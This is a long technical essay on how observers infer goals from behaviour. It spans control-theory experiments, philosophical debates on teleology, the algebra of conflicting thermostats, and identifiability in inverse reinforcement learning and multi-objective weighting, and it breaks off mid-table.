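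Willett and colleagues also built a computer model of the volunteer that only controlled the knot's position. Given the demonstrator's pen movements, the model accounted for 97% of the variation in the volunteer's, and it traced almost the same "kangaroos". This shows that someone could produce the drawing without intending to draw anything. But it doesn't rule out that the volunteer was trying to mirror the demonstrator, because someone with that aim would have moved in nearly the same way. We know the volunteer's aim mainly from the instruction they were given.

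An observer who didn't know the instruction could still tell these two aims apart by adding a further disturbance. Suppose the demonstrator's half of the band were twice as stiff as the volunteer's. The knot would stay over the dot only if the volunteer moved two centimetres for each centimetre the demonstrator moved. A volunteer who was controlling the knot would make this larger movement, while one who was mirroring the demonstrator would still move one centimetre, and the knot would drift.

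The viewers of the video saw disturbances throughout, as the demonstrator's pen pulled at the knot. They had difficulty because a well-controlled variable hardly moves, so there is little to notice. Powers measured this with people who used a handle to hold a cursor still on a screen while a hidden, random signal pushed it up and down. The handle's position correlated above .99 with the hidden signal and usually below .1 with the cursor, even though the cursor was the only thing the participants could see. An observer who looks for whatever varies along with a person's actions will find the disturbance and dismiss the controlled variable as irrelevant. To find the controlled variable, the observer has to work out how far something would have moved if nobody had interfered, and then notice that it moved less.

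Powers also changed the handle so that it moved the cursor up to three times as far near the edges of the screen as in the middle. Most participants noticed no difference and held the cursor as steady as before, but the graph of their handle movements against the hidden signal changed from a straight line to a curve. The curve's shape came from the handle, and an experimenter who took it for a fact about the person would have made the mistake Powers calls the behavioural illusion.

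### When nobody proposes the right variable

The test can reject or support a guess, but the experimenter has to supply the guess. In another of Powers's experiments, the screen showed four cursors, each with its own random disturbance. One handle moved all four, with the first and third going one way and the second and fourth going the other. People could hold any one cursor still. With practice, they could also keep two level, or keep three in a straight line or at a fixed angle. Powers counted at least 16 such possibilities, and for a similar display with three cursors he thought the number was unlimited once he included patterns of movement.

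Suppose a participant is keeping the first and fourth cursors level with each other, but the observer has considered only single cursors. To keep them level, the participant sets the handle to half the difference between the two disturbances, which puts both cursors at the average of the disturbances. If the disturbances are independent and equally large, each of these cursors has half the variance it would have with the handle still, giving it a stability factor of 0.5. The observer might well conclude that the participant is trying, not very successfully, to hold one of them still. *Control of Size* recommends searching for the definition that gives the highest stability factor, but here the search succeeds only if someone thinks of measuring the gap between the cursors. Covering the cursors one at a time would provide a useful hint, because control would fail when either of the two was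 hidden.

An experiment may correctly identify one goal and miss others. Willett and colleagues accept that the volunteer had a hierarchy of goals, in which keeping the knot over the dot served the larger aim of following instructions. Tugging on the band would not reveal that larger aim, so the experimenter would have to change the instruction and see whether the volunteer did something else.

The size and speed of the disturbance also matter. Yin notes that a pigeon in a hurricane may move much like a rock of the same weight. A cuttlefish does not correct its strike if the prey is pulled away just after its tentacles shoot out, but he warns against concluding from this that it controls nothing, because the change may have been too abrupt.

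An AI agent may also have no reference value to defend. Suppose the delivery robot aims only to be as quick as possible. If roadworks add three minutes to the six-minute road route, the robot stays on the road, because the park route takes ten. Its trip takes the full three minutes longer, so the test suggests that it does not control its travel time. If the roadworks add an hour, the robot goes through the park and loses only four minutes, so it seems to be defending its travel time strongly. Its goal is the same in both cases, but it is not trying to maintain any particular travel time.

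## What happens when one system controls for several things?

An observer can test for a controlled variable only if the system manages to control something. Israel Scheffler discussed cases of failure in "Thoughts on Teleology" (1958) and again in a 1963 book. In the book, a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door, but the door never opens. The dog seems to be trying to get out, but no record of its behaviour will show it escaping.

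### Absent goals and rival goals

Scheffler was criticising philosophers such as Richard Braithwaite, who had followed the 1943 essay in looking for goals in patterns of behaviour. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) explains that these philosophers ascribe a goal to a kind of system after seeing such systems reach the same outcome by different paths and despite disturbances. On this view, it is unclear how a system that always fails could have a goal. *Teleology* (Tugby 2024) shows that feedback makes the difficulty worse, because scientists may spend years looking for an element that does not exist, and a nonexistent element cannot send signals to correct their course.

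Braithwaite could have dropped the requirement of success, but then he would have needed another way to identify the goal. In another of Scheffler's examples, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. The crouching fits both the goal of catching a mouse and the goal of catching a bird. Scheffler called this the "difficulty of multiple goals".

Asking what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared does not settle what its goal was. It would have chased the mouse, which suggests that the mouse was its goal. But Scheffler pointed out that the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream, and that does not make cream the goal of its crouching. Tugby adds that the prediction can fail even when the goal is right. The dog may be trying to leave the cave, but turn back when the door opens on a deep freeze. Limiting the prediction to cases in which the dog's goal stays the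 same would use the idea of a goal to define a goal.

These objections are more serious for a definition of goals than for an experiment, because an experimenter can narrow down one goal without a formula that covers every possible goal. The bowl of cream shows what else the cat would pursue, but not what its crouching depends on. An experimenter could test that by blocking the mousehole. If the cat leaves when the hole is blocked, but stays when someone removes a bowl of cream from the kitchen, then the crouching has to do with the hole. Feeding the cat first would help to show whether it wants the mouse or just a meal.

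*A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976) notes that most philosophers writing on the subject were trying to replace terms such as "goal" and "purpose" with non-teleological ones. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) take another approach, which they call field theory. They argue that a goal-directed thing moves within a much larger field that guides it wherever it strays, as the sound spreading from a ship guides a homing torpedo. For Scheffler's cat, the field might be the smell of mice around the hole, which would suggest that its goal is the mouse rather than the bird or the cream. Some ambiguity remains, because a torpedo will also follow a decoy that sounds like the ship. Knowing that sound guides the torpedo doesn't settle whether its goal is the ship or the noise.

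McShea and Babcock also describe a man who clears pine cones from his front yard. He would rather do something else but thinks he should clear them, and the net result of these competing wants is a resigned decision to get on with the job. His neighbours see him picking up pine cones but not the wants that led to it.

### Two machines and one temperature

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau describes a simpler case of several influences with one net result. Mammals keep their blood at about 90% water. The kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, each responding only to the concentration of water in the blood.

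Bedau uses this example against the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who wanted a condition that would separate goal-directed systems from things like a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Requiring two independent restoring forces would not exclude a steel pendulum hanging above a magnet, because both gravity and magnetism bring it back. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude the pendulum, but also the kidneys and muscles. Bedau blames such failures on trying to describe goals in purely quantitative terms, without reference to value.

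An observer could also infer a goal that neither organ has in this example. Suppose the kidneys removed water whenever the concentration was above 88%, and the muscles released water just as strongly whenever it was below 92%. The blood would still settle near 90%, although neither organ has a reference value of 90%.

The heated room allows an exact version of this problem. Suppose an air conditioner has a setting of 18 degrees and a gain of 60, while a heater in the same room has a setting of 23 degrees and a gain of 40. Both machines read the same thermometer. If $o_1$ and $o_2$ are their outputs in degrees, with cooling as a negative number, then

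$$x = o_1 + o_2 + d, \qquad o_1 = 60(18 - x), \qquad o_2 = 40(23 - x)$$

Substituting the outputs into the first equation and collecting the terms in $x$ gives

$$x = \frac{60 \times 18 + 40 \times 23 + d}{1 + 60 + 40} = \frac{2000 + d}{101}$$

This is the formula for the single thermostat with a setting of 20 and a gain of 100.

| | Room temperature $x$ | Air conditioner $o_1$ | Heater $o_2$ | Net output |
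|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild day ($d = 10$) | 19.90 | −114.06 | 123.96 | 9.90 |
| Freezing day ($d = -10$) | 19.70 | −102.18 | 131.88 | 29.70 |

The room temperature and the net output match those of the single thermostat on both days. No household machine could cool a room by 114 degrees, but the result doesn't depend on such high gains. With gains of 6 and 4, the pair would behave like one thermostat with a setting of 20 and a gain of 10.

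The same thing happens with any number of linear loops that sense and act on one variable. Their gains add up, and the apparent reference value $\bar r$ is the average of their settings, weighted by gain:

$$x = \frac{G\bar r + d}{1 + G}, \qquad G = \sum_i G_i, \qquad \bar r = \frac{\sum_i G_i r_i}{\sum_i G_i}$$

An observer can work out the combined gain $G$ and reference value $\bar r$ from readings on two days, but there are four unknowns, because each machine has its own gain and setting. An air conditioner set to 10 and a heater set to 30, each with a gain of 50, would also give a combined gain of 100 and a reference value of 20. Recording the room temperature for another year would not help, because every pair of machines with the same $G$ and $\bar r$ follows the same formula in any weather that keeps both machines running.

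It is not obvious whether 20 degrees is a goal of the pair. When the weather changes, the pair corrects departures from 20 just as the single thermostat does. But some cybernetic theorists hold that a system's goal is the one it represents internally. *Teleology* discusses a version by Adams, who treated the position of a thermostat's dial as such a representation. On his view, the machines have goals of 18 and 23, and neither has a goal of 20. Tugby doubts that a thermostat is complex enough to represent anything. Whether or not the dials represent goals, they matter for prediction because their settings help determine what will happen if one of the machines breaks down.

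### The same result for objectives

An agent that weighs objectives against each other can produce the same behaviour without any feedback loops. Suppose a computer chooses how much to heat or cool the room. It tries to keep the total penalty as low as possible, with one penalty for departing from 18 degrees, another for departing from 23, and a third for the effort:

$$J = 60(x - 18)^2 + 40(x - 23)^2 + o^2, \qquad x = o + d$$

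At the lowest penalty, the slope of $J$ with respect to $o$ is zero. This gives

$$o = 60(18 - x) + 40(23 - x)$$

which is the combined output of the air conditioner and the heater. The computer therefore keeps the room at the same temperatures as they do.

The two temperature penalties also reduce to one:

$$60(x - 18)^2 + 40(x - 23)^2 = 100(x - 20)^2 + 600$$

The 600 is what remains of the disagreement between the two objectives, since no temperature can satisfy both. It is the same at every temperature, so it can't affect the computer's choice. At 19 degrees and at 21 degrees, for example, both sides come to 700. For weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and targets $a_1$ and $a_2$, the general formula is

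$$w_1(x - a_1)^2 + w_2(x - a_2)^2 = (w_1 + w_2)(x - \bar a)^2 + \frac{w_1 w_2}{w_1 + w_2}(a_1 - a_2)^2$$

where $\bar a$ is the weighted average of the targets. Offering the computer gambles, such as an even chance of 17 or 22 degrees, wouldn't reveal the second objective either. The constant adds the same amount to the average penalty of every gamble.

Penalties on one variable always add up to a single penalty on that variable, whatever their shapes. With quadratic penalties, the sum is also quadratic, which hides the fact that there were two. Suppose instead that the computer loses 60 points for each degree away from 18 and 40 for each degree away from 23. If effort carries no penalty, it will choose exactly 18 rather than compromise at 20, because moving up one degree would add 60 points for the first target and remove only 40 for the second. The second target still affects the total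 penalty, which rises by 20 points between 22 and 23 degrees but by 100 between 23 and 24. An observer who could measure how strongly the computer avoids each temperature would find this jump at 23 and might suspect a second objective, but a single objective with an oddly shaped penalty would produce the same jump.

### How to tell two machines from one

The pair of machines resembles a single thermostat only if the observer measures just the room temperature and the net output. On a day when the room would be at 20 degrees with everything switched off, a thermostat set to 20 does nothing. The air conditioner and the heater also leave the room at 20, but only because one removes 120 degrees while the other adds 120. An electricity meter would show that the two machines are running.

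The observer can learn even more by switching off the air conditioner. The room warms to 22.68 degrees on the mild day and 22.20 on the freezing day, and the formulas for a single loop now give a gain of 40 and a reference value of 23 for the remaining machine. The total gain was 100, so the air conditioner supplied 60, and its setting must have been $(2000 - 40 \times 23)/60 = 18$. If one thermostat set to 20 had been driving both machines, losing the same share of the gain would have left the room at 19.76 and 19.27. But this experiment only works if the observer can switch off one part, which may not be possible with a sealed box.

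An observer who can't switch anything off may be able to separate the variables instead. Suppose someone puts a partition across the room on the 20-degree day, so that each machine senses only its own half and acts on it as strongly as it did on the whole room. The machines were in conflict only because they shared one temperature, so the air conditioner's half now settles at 18.0 degrees and the heater's half at 22.9.

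Limits on output (saturation) can also reveal a conflict. If the air conditioner can remove no more than 100 degrees, it runs at full power on both the mild and the freezing day. The room settles at 20.24 and 19.76 degrees, and the observer's formulas give a gain of 40 and a reference value of 20.5, which is wrong for both machines. But when $d$ is below about −14, the air conditioner drops below full power. The room temperature then changes less for each degree of change in the weather, so the graph has a bend. A single thermostat set to 20 would be far from such a limit, since it needs to add only 9.90 degrees on the mild day.

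A difference in speed can show that there are two mechanisms, but not that they have different goals. Suppose the air conditioner responds at once, the heater responds slowly, and the room itself takes no time to change temperature. When the weather turns from mild to freezing, the room first falls from 19.90 to 19.57 degrees and then climbs to 19.70 as the heater catches up. A single loop that responded at one speed would not produce this pattern. The observer can work out from the first drop that the faster machine has a gain of 60, and then from the settled temperatures that the slower one has a gain of 40. But the observer cannot work out the settings, because settings of 10 and 35 would produce the same curve, and so would one thermostat set to 20 that drove both machines.

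### Hierarchies and separate variables

The air conditioner and the heater conflict because each has a fixed setting for the same temperature. In a control hierarchy, one controller changes another's setting to reach its own target. Suppose a thermostat controls the living room, and the bedroom next door has no heater and stays three degrees colder. A second controller senses the bedroom's temperature and slowly adjusts the thermostat until the bedroom reaches 17 degrees and the living room settles at 20. If someone opens the bedroom window a little and the difference grows to five degrees, the second controller raises the setting until the living room is at 22.

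The two conflicting machines brought the room to neither 18 nor 23 degrees, but the hierarchy keeps the bedroom at 17 by changing the living room's temperature. An observer who measured only the living room would find a reference value of about 20 before someone opened the window and about 22 afterwards, and might think the whole system's goal had changed when only the thermostat's setting had. The observer could discover the mistake by disturbing each room in turn. If a draught cools the living room, the system brings it back to 20, but if a draught cools the bedroom, the system makes the living room warmer.

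Living things may contain many levels of control. *Teleology* describes cells, tissues and organs as systems whose goals typically contribute to those of the larger systems they belong to. Even a single activity may serve several systems. Eating an insect helps a bird to survive, and arguably helps its species and its genes as well. Anyone asking about the goal of an activity therefore has to say which system they mean. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat an organism's goals as temporary states within a network of means and ends. If they are right, an observer should expect some reference values to change over time.

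A loop's speed may be a clue to the level at which it operates. *Motor Control as the Control of Perception* (Marken, Mansell and Khatib, 2013) describes an experiment in which students watched shapes of different sizes appear one after another around a circle. On each trial, the experimenters asked them to keep one aspect of the display constant: the shape, the direction of motion or the order of the sizes. The computer changed each aspect at random times, and the students could correct a change by pressing the mouse button. Each picture lasted between 50 and 450 milliseconds.

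At the fastest rate, the 14 students in the analysis controlled shape best, then motion, then the order of the sizes. Control of motion improved as the display slowed to 200 milliseconds per picture, while control of the order improved significantly only between 200 and 450 milliseconds. The action was the same each time, so Marken and colleagues argue that the delay comes from perceiving more complex things, which their theory places higher in the hierarchy. A simpler explanation for part of the advantage for shape may be that one picture is enough to show a shape, while motion and order both need at least two, though this wouldn't explain the difference between motion and order. The students also controlled only one aspect at a time, so the experiment doesn't show that one loop sets the reference value of another.

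Because the computer disturbed the three aspects separately, an observer could work out which one a student was controlling by checking which kind of change led to a button press. The presses alone would not have been enough. Inferring the goals is even easier when a system controls each variable by separate means. For example, a boat may have an autopilot that holds its heading and a pump that keeps down the water in the hull. An observer can test the autopilot by pushing the bow sideways and the pump by emptying a bucket of water into the boat, and neither test interferes with the other.

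The delivery robot is an intermediate case between the boat and the room with two machines. Its choice of route affects both time and danger, so it cannot pursue its objectives separately. But roadworks can add minutes to a route without making it more dangerous, so an observer can look for the delay at which the robot changes route and start to infer how much weight it gives each objective. If danger always rose in fixed proportion to time, the observer could not make this comparison, and the robot's two objectives would look like one.

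## Which reward functions fit the same behaviour?

Even when an agent has only one reward function and an observer knows exactly how it chooses, for example that it always takes the best action, the observer can be unsure what the agent wants, because many reward functions usually fit the same policy. In **inverse reinforcement learning**, the observer tries to work out the reward function from the agent's actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the optimal way of controlling a system reveals the coefficients of a quadratic cost, such as the temperature penalties in the heated room. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals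 learn and to build agents that could do a task well. They also thought that a reward function often describes behaviour more briefly than a policy does.

### What an agent's choices rule out

Imagine an agent on a path with three places: A, B and a goal. At A and B it can move on or wait, and it always moves on. Once it reaches the goal, it stays there. For now, suppose it collects a reward of $r_A$, $r_B$ or $r_G$ for every step that ends at A, B or the goal, respectively.

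Ng and Russell found the exact condition under which a reward function fits an optimal policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

$R$ lists the reward for each state, and $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are tables of the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the agent's policy and under action $a$. The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the long-run value of each state to an agent that keeps to its policy. The inequality therefore requires that no other action would have led somewhere better. For the agent on the path, with $\gamma = 0.9$, it comes down to two conditions:

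$$r_G \ge r_B, \qquad r_A \le 0.1\, r_B + 0.9\, r_G$$

Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 meet both conditions, but so do rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 1, which would make A nearly as rewarding to the agent as the goal.

Amin and Singh distinguish three sources of this ambiguity. One is the constant reward, which makes every place worth the same. Every policy is then optimal, including the one the observer saw, so no further experiment can rule this reward out. Another is the choice of units, since doubling every reward changes no decision. Adding the same amount to every step also changes no decision, as long as the agent can't affect how many steps there are. If the trip ended at the goal, an extra point per step could make it worth waiting at B forever.

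Amin and Singh call these two kinds of ambiguity "representational" and consider them superficial in some ways. Their view is convincing for units, but less so for the constant reward, because an agent with no preferences differs from one that prefers to reach the goal. The constant reward is still a poor explanation of consistent behaviour, since an indifferent agent would move on every time only by luck.

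The remaining source is "experimental" ambiguity, between rewards that fit the observed behaviour but would lead to different behaviour in another environment. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square $x$. It may care only about $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square $y$ on the way. The delivery robot's ice penalty was ambiguous in the same way, because its log covered only the summer.

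### Potential shaping

Rewards can differ far more than these examples suggest. Suppose now that the trip ends at the goal, and that the agent gets one point for arriving there and nothing for any other step. Give each place $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, with zero for any place where the trip ends. Then change the reward for every step to

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

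This change is called **potential shaping**. It never alters which policy is best, as the return of a whole run shows:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \big[ r_t + \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \big] = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each place along the way enters the sum twice with opposite signs, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves. These two terms cancel, so only the potential of the starting place remains, which the agent can't change.

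With $\gamma = 0.9$, let the potential be $\Phi(B) = 5$ at B and zero everywhere else. The reward for the step from A to B is now $0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$, and the reward for the step from B to the goal is $1 + 0 - 5 = -4$. The return from A is $4.5 + 0.9 \times (-4) = 0.9$, the same as before. The last column of this table uses a different potential, explained below.

| Step | Original reward | With $\Phi(B) = 5$ | With $\Phi(A) = 0.9$, $\Phi(B) = 1$ |
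|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| B to the goal | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Waiting at A | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Waiting at B | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The agent gains 4.5 points by entering B but loses them again when it leaves, so the middle column doesn't show that it loves B and hates the goal. Staying in B doesn't avoid the loss, because waiting gives −0.5 per step, which adds up to −5 after discounting if the agent waits forever. Leaving for the goal gives −4, so the goal is better than waiting by one point, as it was under the original reward. The agent couldn't gain by going round in circles either. If a path led back from B to A, taking it would give −5, and the round trip from A would return $4.5 - 0.9 \times 5 = 0$. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that single steps round a loop may carry positive shaping rewards,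 but no policy can raise its total by looping.

The middle column would mislead only someone who looked at steps one at a time. An agent walking along the path never has to choose between a single step from A to B and a single step from B to the goal. If we could ask it which it preferred, its answer under the original reward would be the opposite of its answer under the shaped one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited comparisons of this kind, between fragments of paths, would determine the reward for every possible step if the answers contained random errors of a known form.

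The potential has to be zero where a trip ends because the agent never leaves that place, so it never loses the points the potential added when it arrived. Suppose B also had a side exit worth two points. The agent would take the exit rather than the goal, which is worth one. If the goal had a potential of 5, however, reaching it would earn $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$ points, and the agent would go there instead.

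Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. They also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. For any other added reward, there is some environment and original reward where none of the policies that are best with the addition was best without it. But an observer usually sees only one environment, and many more rewards may fit the behaviour there. On the path, for example, an optimal agent would behave the same way whether the goal were worth 1 point or 1,000.

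Some methods deal with the ambiguity by choosing one of the rewards that fit. Ng and Russell preferred a reward that had few non-zero entries and made the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin. Choosing the reward with the fewest non-zero entries would select the first column of the table. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses similar assumptions about sparsity and structure. Such a choice may be sensible, but the behaviour is not evidence for it. Engineers often add shaping rewards to help an agent learn, so the agent could have been trained on the reward in the middle column.

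### Agents that sometimes choose the worse action

An agent that always takes its best action reveals nothing about how much better that action is. Cao and colleagues study an agent that also gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied (its *entropy*), with a known weight $\lambda$. Such an agent takes every action sometimes, and takes better ones more often:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

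$Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards, including later bonuses. If the agent takes one action nine times as often as another, the first action's $Q$ must be higher by $\lambda \ln 9$, or about $2.2\lambda$. This fixes the units and rules out the constant reward, which would make every action equally common.

Even so, the observer can't recover the reward. Cao and colleagues show that the rewards $f(s,a)$ that fit a given policy are exactly those of the form

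$$f(s, a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s') + v(s)$$

where $v$ may be any function of the state. Each choice of $v$ gives one reward function, for which $v$ is the long-run value of each state. A count of unknowns shows why this freedom remains. With three states and two actions, the reward consists of six numbers. The policy supplies only three, because the probabilities of the two actions in each state must add up to one. That leaves three free numbers, one for each state.

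If we choose $v = 0$, the formula reduces to $f(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s)$. An agent with this reward needs no foresight, because each action's immediate reward already reflects how often the agent takes it. The last column of the table gives a reward of this kind for the optimal agent. It uses the agent's expected returns from A and B as potentials, which makes the reward zero for moving on and slightly negative for waiting. An agent that looked only one step ahead would then behave just like one that was planning to reach the goal. Behaviour in this environment therefore can't show whether the agent cares about the goal or only dislikes waiting. Ngo and colleagues' definition of an internally represented goal requires the agent to predict outcomes, so only an agent that cares about the goal would have one.

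More data will not remove this ambiguity. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They show that the squared error in the estimated weights falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of recorded runs, but their measure of error excludes differences that behaviour can't reveal. They also extend the earlier results on ambiguity to environments with infinitely many states and actions. Economists face the same limit when they estimate preferences from sequences of choices, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the theorem partly to a 2002 econometrics paper by Magnac and Thesmar. Given this limit, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to select one reward from the set and estimates that one.

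### When the ambiguity is harmless

The observer often doesn't need to know which reward is the true one. Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity unproblematic if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. For example, the observer can use any column of the table to predict what the agent will do on the same path tomorrow.

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the choices of a noisy agent, such as the one Cao and colleagues describe, reveal how the true reward ranks every policy in that environment. An optimal agent's choices reveal which policies are best, but usually not how the others compare. For example, if a robot always takes the best of three routes, an observer can't tell which of the other two it would choose next. The full ranking matters if someone uses the inferred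 reward to train another agent, because training may not find the best policy.

An optimal agent's record also gives little information about the rewards in places it could visit but never does. If the delivery robot always avoids the motorway, the motorway might carry a penalty of 10 points or 10,000. The record does rule out a large bonus there, since the robot would have collected it.

With several agents, an observer may care only about how they respond to one another. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims to find a reward that leads to roughly the same best responses as a player's true reward, rather than recover the true reward exactly. It also shows that observing a single fixed pair of policies may not be enough even for this weaker aim.

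### When a new environment exposes the difference

Two rewards that imply the same behaviour now may imply different behaviour after a change. Suppose the agent at B becomes more short-sighted, and its discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Under the original reward it still moves on, because moving on earns one point and staying earns none. Under the shaped reward in the middle column, the agent loses 4 points by moving on but now loses only $0.5/(1 - 0.5) = 1$ by waiting forever. An observer who had settled on that column would therefore wrongly predict that the agent will stay at B.

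This prediction would be wrong for any discount factor below 0.875. With a larger potential at B, a smaller change in the discount factor would be enough to make it wrong. At $\Phi(B) = 101$, for instance, the prediction fails for any discount factor below 0.899. Skalse and Abate prove a general version: if a method can't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions, then any change of discount factor, however small, removes the guarantee that the inferred reward will have the right best policies. The only exception is an environment where the agent's actions don't affect what happens next.

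Potential shaping is harmless if only the effects of actions change, but what Skalse and colleagues call *S′-redistribution* is not. It moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the average the same. Suppose the delivery robot arrives on time on 80% of its trips by road and late on the rest. It gets 1 point for arriving on time by road, nothing for arriving late, and 0.6 for taking the reliable route through the park. The road is worth 0.8 points on average, but it would also be worth 0.8 if the robot got nothing for arriving on time and 4 points for arriving late.

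If the robot is noisy, with $\lambda = 1$, both rewards imply that it will take the road on 55% of trips. Now suppose heavier traffic makes it late on half of its road trips:

| | Average reward by road | Share of trips by road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point on time, 0 late | 0.5 | 48% |
| 0 points on time, 4 late | 2.0 | 80% |

The first robot now slightly prefers the park. The second prefers the road much more strongly than before, because it is more likely to be late. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the effects of actions have changed, redistribution can give an action any average reward, provided that rewards can vary with the next state.

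These theorems concern what an observer can guarantee, so they don't show that an inferred reward will usually be wrong. Most people would rightly doubt that a delivery robot prefers to be late, but that judgement comes from what they know about delivery robots rather than from the log.

### Learning from more than one environment

The traffic that misled the observer can also resolve the ambiguity, if the observer watches how the robot responds to it. Let $x$ and $y$ be the rewards for arriving on time and late by road, and let $z$ be the reward for the park. With $\lambda = 1$, the robot's choices in the two kinds of traffic reveal how much better the road is than the park:

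$$0.8x + 0.2y - z = 0.2, \qquad 0.5x + 0.5y - z = -0.1$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $x - y = 1$, and then $z = x - 0.4$. The rewards must be 1, 0 and 0.6, or these numbers with the same constant added to each. The observer now knows that the robot prefers to be on time.

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that an observer can infer the reward up to a constant from two agents that share it but have different discount factors or act in environments that work differently enough. The theorem assumes that both agents choose in the noisy way described above, and that the observer knows $\lambda$ and both agents' exact policies. It also assumes that an action in a given state has the same reward in both environments. The robot's average reward for taking the road falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so the theorem applies only if "on time" and "late" are treated as states with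 their own rewards.

The precise condition for "differently enough" is hard to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent test on the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent equations it contains. If only the discount factors differ, the observer writes a matrix of how each action moves the agent between states and subtracts the other actions' matrices from the first. Together, the differences must have a rank one less than the number of states. The path from A to the goal has three states, and moving on and waiting differ in two independent ways, so two noisy agents with different discount factors would reveal the reward up to a constant. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward from agents with different discount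 factors, and also by keeping the discount factor at 0.9 and changing the chance of a random step from 40% to 20%.

A single agent can be enough if it has a deadline. Cao and colleagues show that if an agent has a fixed number of steps left and its reward stays the same over time, the way its choices change as the deadline approaches may reveal that reward up to a constant. The observer has to know what the agent gets at the end. On the path, three steps starting from A would be enough.

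Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments for an optimal agent whose rewards depend only on the state. The observer first finds the best and worst states by giving the agent choices between pairs of states. For each remaining state, the observer offers the agent a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds until the agent switches its choice shows where the state's reward lies between those of the worst and best states. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used similar gambles to define utility. Because one environment can test many states at once, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the error allowed.

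Few observers can change an agent's environment so freely, but someone studying an agent in a maze might be able to move the walls. In the earlier example, the agent prefers square $y$ if $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4 steps away. If its discount factor were 0.8 and it still chose $x$ when $x$ was 10 steps away and $y$ was 4, the reward at $y$ would have to be between $0.8^7$ and $0.8^6$ of the reward at $x$, or about 21% to 26%. Amin and Singh also simulated mazes of 100 squares in which one square was worth 10 points and five were worth 1. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts to infer the rewards misjudged some square by more than 5 points. They propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and prove that this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan.

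Some rewards cannot be inferred from behaviour, however many environments the observer tries. Suppose the delivery robot gets 10 points for every sunny minute. It cannot affect the weather, so it earns those points whichever route it takes, and they never influence its choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer cannot determine the reward from any number of agents when part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agents' actions.

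An observer who cannot identify the reward may still be able to predict behaviour in a new environment. By Rolland and colleagues' test, this is possible exactly when watching another agent in the new environment would add no information about the reward beyond what the earlier agents provided. They tried the test in a grid where wind pushed the agent about. After they had observed four agents in different winds, the reward was still ambiguous, but every reward that fitted the observations gave the right policy in a new wind.

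They also simulated a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity varied at random. In two versions of the simulation, observations of the firm were not enough to determine its reward for every combination of state and action. Once the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the same observations determined all three weights exactly. This works only if the observer already knows the right three quantities, just as someone testing for a controlled variable has to think of the right variable to test.

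## Can several objectives and their weights be recovered from choices?

In the simulated firm, the researchers knew which three quantities mattered and only had to find the weights. An observer can do the same for the delivery robot if it cares only about speed and safety. Suppose the observer scores each route out of 10 for speed and for safety. The main road scores 10 for speed and 2 for safety, the park scores 2 for speed and 10 for safety, and a third route through side streets scores 7 for both.

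One route *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The side streets would dominate a route that scored (6, 5), and a robot that cared only about speed and safety would have no reason to take the dominated route. The **Pareto front** is the set of options that no other option dominates. All three of the robot's routes are on it, so dominance doesn't show which one the robot should take. Choosing between them requires a **scalarisation**, a rule that combines the scores into one number. The simplest is a weighted sum, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

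$$u = w \times \text{speed} + (1 - w) \times \text{safety}$$

### Narrowing down the weights

If the robot maximises a weighted sum, each of its choices puts a limit on $w$:

| Choice | What it requires | Range left for $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) over (10, 2) | $7 > 2 + 8w$ | below 0.625 |
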